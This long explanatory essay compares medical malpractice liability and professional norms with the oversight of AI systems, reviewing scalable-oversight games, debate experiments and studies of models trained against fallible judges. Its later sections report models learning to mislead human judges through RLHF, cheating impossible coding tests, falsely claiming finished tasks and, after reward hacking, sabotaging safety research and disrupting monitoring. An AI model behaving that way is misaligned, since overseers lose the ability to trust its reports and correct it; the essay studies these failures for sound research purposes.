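The asymmetry is harder to explain by fear alone. If fear of lawsuits had been making doctors give better care than they would otherwise choose, some should have given worse care when the standard was lowered. Perhaps they kept their habits, or the law had never been the reason they were careful. A higher standard might then work partly because doctors who already want to do well learn from it what good care now requires. That would fit the editorial's remark that malpractice law also communicates duties of care. Frakes and Jena did not test this explanation.

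Some studies do find that the threat of liability improves care. Lakdawalla and Seabury used differences in the generosity of local juries, which affect how much doctors stand to lose, and concluded that liability modestly reduces patient deaths. Frakes and Jena cite a 2008 study by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod in which caps on damages led to more preventable complications in childbirth. Overall, the evidence suggests that extra liability improves care a little in some settings but not detectably in most.

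### Defensive medicine

Lawsuits can change what doctors do without making care better. Defensive medicine means ordering tests, referrals or procedures mainly to avoid a lawsuit or to have a defence against one, or avoiding patients and operations that seem likely to end in court. The doctor anticipates the sanction and optimizes his conduct against it, lowering his expected penalty without taking the extra care it is meant to encourage.

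In Sage and Underhill's breast cancer example, a gynaecologist sends a woman to a radiologist for a mammogram, the radiologist sends her to a surgeon for a biopsy, and the surgeon sends her back to the gynaecologist. Each referral may be reasonable on its own, but the series also gives every doctor a record showing that he passed the problem on.

It is hard to measure how much the threat of a lawsuit changes doctors' conduct because, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* explains, few places have both patients who can sue and similar patients who cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied one such place, the US military's health system, in *Defensive Medicine*. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their family members can. Both groups can sue over care in a civilian hospital.

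Frakes and Gruber studied what happened when military bases closed their hospitals, because service members differ from their families and comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. A closure pushes both groups towards civilian care, but only the service members gain a right to sue. The change in the families' care shows the effect of the move itself, and any further change among service members suggests an effect of the right to sue.

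Frakes and Gruber found that doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. If that is right, the threat of a lawsuit leads doctors to provide extra care that protects them without detectably helping patients, which fits the definition of gaming. However, Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. The active-duty patients they studied are mostly young and fit, so harm from slightly less care might be too rare to detect. Doctors with immunity were also still subject to licensing and hospital discipline.

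Defensive medicine also includes avoiding procedures that might lead to a lawsuit. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* reports how often older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had surgery for two shoulder problems. In states with one type of rule that lowers liability, the surgery rate was 5 percentage points higher for torn tendons and 2 points higher for fractures. Surgeons in other states may be holding back for fear of lawsuits. But caps on damages for pain and suffering showed no clear relation to surgery, and states that limit liability may differ in other ways. The rates also do not show whether the additional operations helped patients.

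Defensive medicine is expensive, but insurers can at least see needless scans in the bills they pay. Shortcuts that nobody notices don't appear there, so a 5% rise in spending is little help in estimating how many the same pressure encourages.

### Professional norms and the gaps in contracts

If the threat of a lawsuit explains little, Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on the economics of medical care offers another reason why doctors take care over work that no one checks. Patients cannot try out an operation before they buy it and often cannot judge it afterwards, so an ordinary market would serve them badly. Arrow argued that society makes up for this partly by expecting doctors to care about patients' welfare in a way it does not expect of salesmen. The doctor's obligation to do good work is part of what patients pay for, and a doctor who visibly chased income would lose their trust.

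*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies a similar idea to AI. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court could never verify some of the terms. A reward in training has similar gaps, as Hadfield and Koh also point out.

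In one example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, and then somebody puts a vase in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid the same way walks around the vase, because her agreement includes unwritten terms. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she might feel guilty or ashamed.

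Paying for the vase and losing the job are sanctions, so they depend on somebody finding out. Guilt is part of the intrinsic cost m, and a person can feel it even when nobody finds out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think guilt and shame are important in people because people can feel them in response to imagined judgment as well as real judgment. They cite Adam Smith's idea that a person can view his own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator".

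They think writing all the norms into the reward would not work, because norms depend too much on context. The boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, and then nobody would care about a vase, unless it was sacred to those same patients. They suggest building systems that can predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and that count predicted condemnation as a loss.

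Such a system would have something like a conscience, since it would incur the loss even if nobody discovered the act. But the predictor would be fitted to human judgments, so optimizing against it would carry the same risks as optimizing against a reward model. The predictor would also have little basis for penalizing a failure that nobody had ever complained about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) conjecture that alignment needs support from outside norms, but they report no experiment testing this.

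Penalties may also weaken the norms they are supposed to support. Sage and Underhill warn that liability, like other financial incentives, may crowd out doctors' other motives for practising well, such as concern for patients, pleasure in mastering their field, and loyalty to a team. In the toy model, m would then fall as the penalty P rises. Raising P from 5 to 50 adds 40.5 to the expected penalty for the visible shortcut but only 0.45 for the hidden one. If the heavier penalty also lowered m by more than 0.45, doctors would have less reason than before to avoid the hidden shortcut. The size of the effect for malpractice is unknown, because the evidence for crowding out that the editorial cites comes from other settings, including economic experiments.

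### Reputation and the Wisconsin hospitals

Reputation is easier to study than conscience because one can publish information about some hospitals and not others. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 hospitals in its area. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than, the same as or worse than expected, given how ill its patients were. The Alliance had the report inserted in the Madison newspaper, and its member employers mailed it to employees' homes.

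In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared the hospitals in the report with Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals, which they randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. After dropping seven hospitals with inadequate data, they surveyed the remaining 115 across all three groups about nine months later. In *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they followed the hospitals' results for two years. Care during childbirth varied most between hospitals, so it provides the clearest evidence.

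| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of efforts to improve childbirth care, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | nearly two-thirds of 12 |

The managers who received private reports knew as much about their own failings as those in the public group, yet far fewer of them acted. If professional pride had been enough, the two groups should have behaved alike. Patients did not drive the change either, since they did not move from low-rated to high-rated hospitals. Managers had expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share. Two years later, people who had come across the report were still better than others at naming the good hospitals.

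These results call for caution because the public group was not random, and the Alliance's earlier work with those hospitals may have made them more responsive. The low-scoring groups were small, and results for heart care pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for hospital size found no difference between public and private reports, because one large hospital in the public group got worse. The public group did better with that hospital removed, but removing it after seeing the results weakens the finding. Private reports also did better than no report in that analysis, so feedback alone may help.

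Most doctors in the area were tied to a single hospital, so a patient who changed hospitals would usually have had to change doctors. Market share might therefore matter more elsewhere. Still, Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, reach a similar conclusion about reputation from a wider set of cases, including UK ambulance services and heart surgery in New York. They contrast these with Scottish reports on hospital outcomes, which officials designed not to damage any hospital's reputation. Hospital staff rarely used the reports, though the data also lacked credibility.

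Reputation and conscience both support professional conduct, but they act on different terms of the deterrence condition. Harm to reputation is a penalty that depends on detection. The Wisconsin report raised d by revealing failures that patients could not have seen for themselves, and raised P by attaching public embarrassment to them. It did nothing about failures that the ratings missed. When Hibbard and colleagues asked how scores would improve by the next report, 62% of respondents mentioned efforts to improve quality, but 15% expected their scores to improve only through changes in how they coded their records.

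### Two readings of a weak sanction

This evidence may mean that doctors are careful mainly because they care about their patients and their reputations, and that the threat of a lawsuit adds only a little. If so, the regime would fail for an agent without those motives, and the record of malpractice law should not reassure anyone who wants to oversee AI in the same way.

The other reading is that malpractice liability never had much effect on how doctors behave. Doctors may be careful or careless for reasons that have little to do with the law. If so, malpractice liability is a poor model for overseeing any agent, human or not. The estimate of 27,179 negligent injuries in one state in one year does not suggest that the system works well.

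The results on lower standards and military immunity favour the first reading for doctors. In both cases the legal threat weakened and researchers detected no decline in care, so something else was probably maintaining its quality. Neither result shows what, because conscience, habit, training and other forms of supervision would all produce the same pattern.

The second reading goes too far when applied to AI, because some of the reasons the law is weak apply only to people. A radiologist who misses a tumour at the end of a long shift was not making a calculated choice, so a heavier penalty might not have prevented the mistake. Sage and Underhill note that research on medical error attributes more of it to how hospitals are organised than to individual inattention or misconduct. Doctors also misjudge the law, and insurance covers most of the cost of a lawsuit. A training update works even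 if the model knows nothing about the law, no insurer absorbs its effect, and it acts on careless failures as readily as on deliberate ones. For failures that overseers can detect, a penalty in training could therefore work much better than a lawsuit does.

The low rate of detection does carry over. If an AI system's errors come to light about as often as negligent injuries led to claims in New York, training will rarely penalise them. Someone who accepts the first reading will then want to give the system values that hold when nobody is checking, and to find a way to confirm that it has them, while someone who accepts the second will focus on better detection.

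These responses overlap more than they seem to, because a profession's values also help its overseers find mistakes. Sage and Underhill observe that much of the liability system depends on professional norms, including norms about expert testimony and honesty about errors. A radiologist who rereads last year's scan and tells the patient about the tumour he missed makes his own punishment more likely. A model might also learn to report its mistakes, but if every reported mistake brought a negative score, training would make the reports rarer.

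## What happens when the overseen party is far more capable than the overseer

Detecting failures better requires someone who can recognise them, and in medicine that is usually another doctor. An AI system far more capable than any doctor would have no such colleague. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much oversight would survive without one.

### Peers as judges

A court that cannot evaluate surgery itself hears testimony from surgeons, and each side's expert points out what the other left out. Review committees, licensing examinations and second readings of old scans also rely on colleagues' expertise. The AI safety writer johnswentworth (2023) similarly argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work.

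A colleague's testimony is useful because he is about as good as the person he judges. Suppose a radiologist and an AI model each misjudge 10% of difficult scans, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, exactly one of them is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, the model is wrong in about 8% of disagreements, and at 0.1% it is wrong in fewer than 1%. A radiologist who testified against such a model would nearly always be mistaken.

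A developer could still penalise the model whenever it disagrees with a radiologist. If radiologists make random mistakes on 10% of scans, the penalty falls on 90% of the model's wrong reports and 10% of its right ones, so it still favours accuracy. But if radiologists all overlook one kind of faint tumour, the model is penalised whenever it correctly reports one, and it learns to overlook them too.

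One check that doesn't require an equally capable overseer is to wait for the outcome. In the discussion under johnswentworth's essay, a commenter lists achievements that were hard to produce and easy to verify, such as the moon landing and a COVID-19 vaccine that succeeded in a conventional trial. But a hospital learns about a missed tumour only if the cancer later comes to light, and interpreting an outcome can take expertise. The commenter notes that Louis XV could offer money and status for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody then had a standard way to test whether a treatment worked.

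An overseer can also look for contradictions. An administrator who knows no radiology could submit the same scan twice under different names and compare the reports. This would expose a model that guesses, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

The remaining option is a rival expert, which might be a second AI model or a group of narrower human specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that span too many fields for any one specialist to solve. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out one proposed answer. The paper uses such partial judgments to estimate a system's performance and to train it, which works only while the specialists can rule something out.

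### Do cleverer agents cost their employers more?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a gradual catastrophe in which AI becomes much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. Law enforcement, for example, might drive down complaints and create a false sense of security. Some AI systems would also begin to seek influence for its own sake, and humans would eventually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this scenario does not fit the large economic literature on principals (employers, clients or owners) and the agents who act for them.

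That literature measures part of the cost of delegation as agency rent, the amount an agent earns beyond what it takes to hire him, because the principal cannot see everything he knows and does. Suppose careful work costs a worker 10 in effort and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs him nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. His employer sees only whether the work succeeded, and she cannot fine him. To make care worthwhile she must pay a bonus of at least 10 / (0.9 − 0.6), or about 33, for each success. He then earns 30 on average for an effort of 10, and the other 20 is his rent. In general

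rent = c q / (p − q)

where c is the cost of taking care, and p and q are the chances that careful and careless work appear to succeed.

The worker in this example reasons perfectly, yet his rent is limited. Hanson points out that economic models usually assume perfect reasoning, which in effect makes their agents infinitely smart, and that these models typically find modest rents and losses. He knows of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects abler advisers would leave the child better off.

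Much depends on the words "all else equal", because the formula includes q but not intelligence. If a more capable worker could make careless work look successful 85% of the time, his rent would rise from 20 to 170, and at 90% no bonus could make him careful. Hanson lists conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden information and actions, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. A wide capability gap would probably worsen at least the first of these. So even if Hanson is right that intelligence does no harm in itself, the principal could still lose heavily because a cleverer agent is harder to check.

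In reply to Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's review of what the economic literature implies for AI risk, Christiano said that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. He expects ordinary rents to accumulate until AI systems have more influence over the future than humans do. People might be richer than before and still mind having lost control, and systems that seek influence might eventually use that influence violently. The agency models don't cover that stage. For example, if a bodyguard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the harm to her does not count as rent.

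Hanson's evidence that rents are modest therefore does not refute Christiano, but Christiano's argument still needs evidence that AI systems would keep what they gain. A system that its owner switches off after each task cannot save anything, and Hanson has said that most of the wealth AI generates could go to its owners.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that the economic models assume enforceable contracts. Agents in those models behave tolerably because a court would punish serious abuse, and nobody can be sure that courts could punish a very powerful AI. In response to the example of the rich child, he cited real child monarchs who were deposed. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, and the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong chose these cases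 because they ended badly, and advisers have deposed adult monarchs too. To show that a wider capability gap makes betrayal more likely, he would have to compare how often advisers betrayed child and adult monarchs. The cases show that a child's safety depends on other capable adults who can restrain the advisers, so Hanson's example also assumes that the advisers have peers.

Carlier and Davidson think contracts would remain enforceable while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other AI systems help enforce them. They also think people would stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement, although this assumes people would notice the breach. When a sanction is applied in training, enforcing it is less of a problem than detecting the violation, because developers can update the model without a court or the model's cooperation. That would change if a model could interfere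 with its own training.

Carlier and Davidson's own objection is that economists have rarely studied a principal who reasons less well than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers that do. Nearly all models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In the example above, the employer sets the bonus knowing that the worker can be careful or careless. She could not set one for a third action that had never occurred to her. In many accounts of AI catastrophe, the system does something its designers never considered, and models that leave out such actions cannot show that they are unlikely.

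Hanson answered that economists build these models to explain real relationships, in which principals are often unaware of something, so they would have had good reason to model unawareness if it caused a large share of real losses. This is a reasonable inference about ordinary employers, but they rarely hire someone whose work no other expert can follow, so economists have had little reason to study that case. Carlier and Davidson also doubt that new models would settle the matter, because the result would depend almost entirely on which actions the modeller assumed the principal had overlooked. The economics still helps identify what to measure, above all how often bad work passes for good, but it doesn't show how often that would happen as the gap in capability widens.

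### When non-experts can buy expert work

People without expertise buy expert work all the time, but *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that they often buy it badly. The essay concerns alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them. The essay treats this as a fairly good outcome because the expert is real and honest. A client who knows as little might instead hire a fraud, or an expert who delivers work that looks right and conceals its faults.

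The essay's main worry is that such a client doesn't notice the failure and so can't correct it. Repeated attempts don't help someone to whom every attempt looks fine. In the toy model, this is the case where d is zero. Better explanations from the expert would help only if whoever designed them already knew which misunderstandings to prevent.

One commenter objected that this argument proves too much, since most white-collar jobs consist of mental work that someone has successfully outsourced. johnswentworth replied that outsourcing usually works for one of three reasons: the buyer could have done the work himself, the buyer only wants to keep up appearances, or the product is highly standardised, like a simple mortgage or will. The commenter answered that no individual could design a whole iPhone or airliner, yet companies build both. johnswentworth thought it was enough for the person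 in charge to be able to do any given piece of the non-standard work, and he guessed that planes built without such a person are far from optimal. He added that his uncle, who runs a septic business, once hired someone to write a custom customer-tracking app, and the result was a mess. Another commenter pointed out that the uncle could see the app was slow and buggy without knowing how to program. johnswentworth agreed but said his uncle would have needed programming skill to choose a competent developer.

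These are anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion measured how often outsourcing succeeds. The explanation is still plausible, because standardisation lets a non-expert overseer rely on judgments experts have already made. Experts have seen thousands of simple wills, so they know what a bad one looks like and can write that down for others. Reading chest scans is also fairly standardised, which helps the hospital as long as its AI model produces the kind of report radiologists already know how to check. New research is not standardised in this way, so a speaker quoted in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is most hopeful about handing AI the parts of alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof.

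A reviewer of the essay defends outsourcing by arguing that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, the reviewer says, someone who solved a hard problem could never convince others, and public debate would be useless. Checking is easier for most human knowledge, but the argument doesn't establish how much easier, or whether it is still easier when the inventor is far more capable than the checker.

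### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between language models. In each game one model acted as the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then plotted each model's rating in a game against its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points ahead in general ability.

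| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks better than the others, but a judge picking a side at random would score 50%. The estimated success rates generally fell further as the capability gap widened.

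These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose ability in the game rises one for one with general ability, and the final model is 400 points ahead of the trusted model. If neither role has an advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each and less than 6% together. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds half the time and two steps together succeed about 58% of the time. Under this model, a chain helps only when the game favors the overseer at equal ability.

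The estimates are rough because they extend fitted lines beyond the games the models played. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest saboteurs did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. Stronger models succeeded more often there because more of their sabotage worked, but they were no better at hiding working sabotage. The models were also following instructions to play the villain, and a model that training has made deceptive may behave differently.

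### Weak judges with expert help

Later experiments have tested whether a rival expert can help a weak judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. The strong model argued for its answer either unopposed or alongside a critic that said whether it agreed and why. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised that score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points under a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

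Elasky and colleagues found two differences between these groups. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In one of the pairs that did not benefit, judges did their own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% after a critic had spoken. They had started to summarise the critic's testimony instead of verifying it. The experiment can't show which difference matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed together. A wide capability gap should make it easier to find a critic who knows more than the judge, but harder for the judge to verify what the critic says.

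Debate also made human judges more accurate, though from a low base. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half of them held a mistaken view of the topic beforehand. Reading a debate between two strong AI models raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 50% after a conversation with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for either statement. Even after a debate, then, judges chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the question before voting did not raise it further.

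The results were less consistent when Carro and colleagues used AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges switched from the correct answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the correct one. Panels of different models showed the reverse. A hospital that replaced human witnesses with several copies of one AI model might therefore get agreement without much additional evidence.

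A skilled rival can also mislead the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people were shown AI debates about detective stories and asked to name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The size of the effect is partly due to selection, since the study included only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Training against a judge's verdicts would also select for manipulations that sway the judge, with many more attempts.

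The form of help matters as well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written text. They relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, and their trust was better placed when they saw only the search results and evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to give useful help to judges who know that the AI they are checking is usually right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers who worked through their disagreements step by step helped the weakest judge 6.3% more on average than a debate did, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

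In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers, which they needed to score the judges. The experiments therefore tested capability gaps where someone could still check the stronger party's answers. A system more capable than every available expert would be harder to oversee and harder to test this way.

Most of them also did not train the expert on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and it learned faster when the judge was weaker. Training a critic alongside it slowed this considerably, and an extra round of debate made up for a weaker judge. But the critic's replies had to be limited in length, because in early runs without a limit it soon won almost every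 exchange by writing more.

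## What AI systems do when trained against an imperfect judge

Developers routinely train AI systems on the verdicts of judges who can be fooled. Whether a system then gets better at its task or only becomes more persuasive seems to depend on what the judge can check and whether honest work is a practical way to score well.

### Winning approval for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system against a reward model fitted to human judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes the system's mistakes harder to spot. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test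 for that problem (34 on average).

The reading task used one of two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. In the programming task, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

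The researchers then recruited 35 readers and 10 university students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
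|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares failures on the same problems, and the trained model's failures were more convincing. The judges had not become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

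Wen and colleagues found that before training, the reading model often argued inconsistently for a wrong answer, sometimes defending one choice and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs now tended to pass. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

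### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but found serious faults in it, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but never the passage, so it could not assess whether an argument was true. The code also cut the passages given to the language model from about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

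They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full passage either. They answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper should have mentioned the omission. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how the repairs would affect the acceptance rates in the table. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in production systems trained on users' reactions.

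The repaired run is the clearest case here of training against an imperfect judge with a good result. The reward model had learned from the general preferences of a chatbot website's users, yet training against it raised true accuracy by 23 percentage points. The model could do the task honestly because the answer was in the passage, and the reward model had enough information to score honest answers higher.

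Neither version matches the hospital, where the AI model has the scan and the administrators cannot read it. In the original experiment both the judge and the language model lacked the passage, and in the repaired one both had it. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer because its judge was weaker than the model, and without a critic the model did learn to win approval for wrong answers.

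Other evidence is consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These figures don't show how many people such language would deceive, but a rating that rises along with misleading language is a poor guide to quality.

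Even correct labels can reward a shortcut. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the advocacy group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 2018 study of models that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The models raised their scores by learning to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### How often current models cheat

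Developers now test finished models for reward hacking, often by setting programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. An honest model would report that the task is impossible, but some models try to cheat the tests. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute cite two such results from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

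The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* repeats the first figure from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes, gives the results for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which allows a comparison between the two models.

| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when instructed not to |
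|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The default rate hardly differs between the three Opus models, but Opus 4.7 responded much better to an instruction not to cheat. Small differences in the table may mean little, because every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with only 40 attempts per model. If so, 45% and 37.5% are three attempts apart.

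Instructing a model not to cheat does not always reduce cheating. In tests where the models had to operate a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6's cheating rate was 31.6% with the instruction and 24% without it, though the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. In tests that the evaluator METR published in 2025, which Rogero reproduces, the rate was still 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

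The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings OpenAI published in the model's system card. GPT-5.5 did considerably worse on this task than GPT-5.4, which made the same false report in 7% of samples, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which did so in 10%. On Apollo's other tests of covert action, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive. Those results are harder to interpret because its reasoning referred to a possible alignment test in about 22% of samples, a higher share than for either predecessor.

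Honest work cannot earn a passing score on an impossible task, so g, the gain from a shortcut in the toy model, is as large as it can be. Serious misconduct is much rarer in ordinary use. According to Rogero, Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and classed nearly 2% as containing flagrant or highly consequential deception about results or weakening of checks. These rates are for finished models, so they don't by themselves show how much of the behaviour came from training on flawed scores, though on one benchmark that Rogero cites, reinforcement learning is associated with higher rates.

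It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three sets of tests. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) also found more cheating among more capable models, except for Anthropic's, while *SpecBench* (2026) found less. The studies used different tasks, and a model that can solve a task honestly has less need to cheat, so the results may depend on how difficult each benchmark is. The change in how models cheat is clearer. Rogero documents a progression from accidental exploits of simple scoring rules to long, deliberate efforts to obtain the answers.

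Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

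METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because little evidence remained on the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

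The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is not necessarily a safe lower bound. Any cheating that METR missed counted as a success, which would make the estimate too high. The model might also have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried, in which case the estimate is too low. An overseer who scores only results cannot distinguish these possibilities. Another limitation is that OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports making no changes to its conclusions as a result.

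### Whether cheating changes wider conduct

An AI system that cheats on tests might behave well otherwise, just as a doctor who pads his bills might still read scans carefully. But rewarded cheating could also generalise to behaviour that the reward didn't cover.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), which Rogero summarises, reports that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but left it in more complex tasks, so an overseer who checked only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

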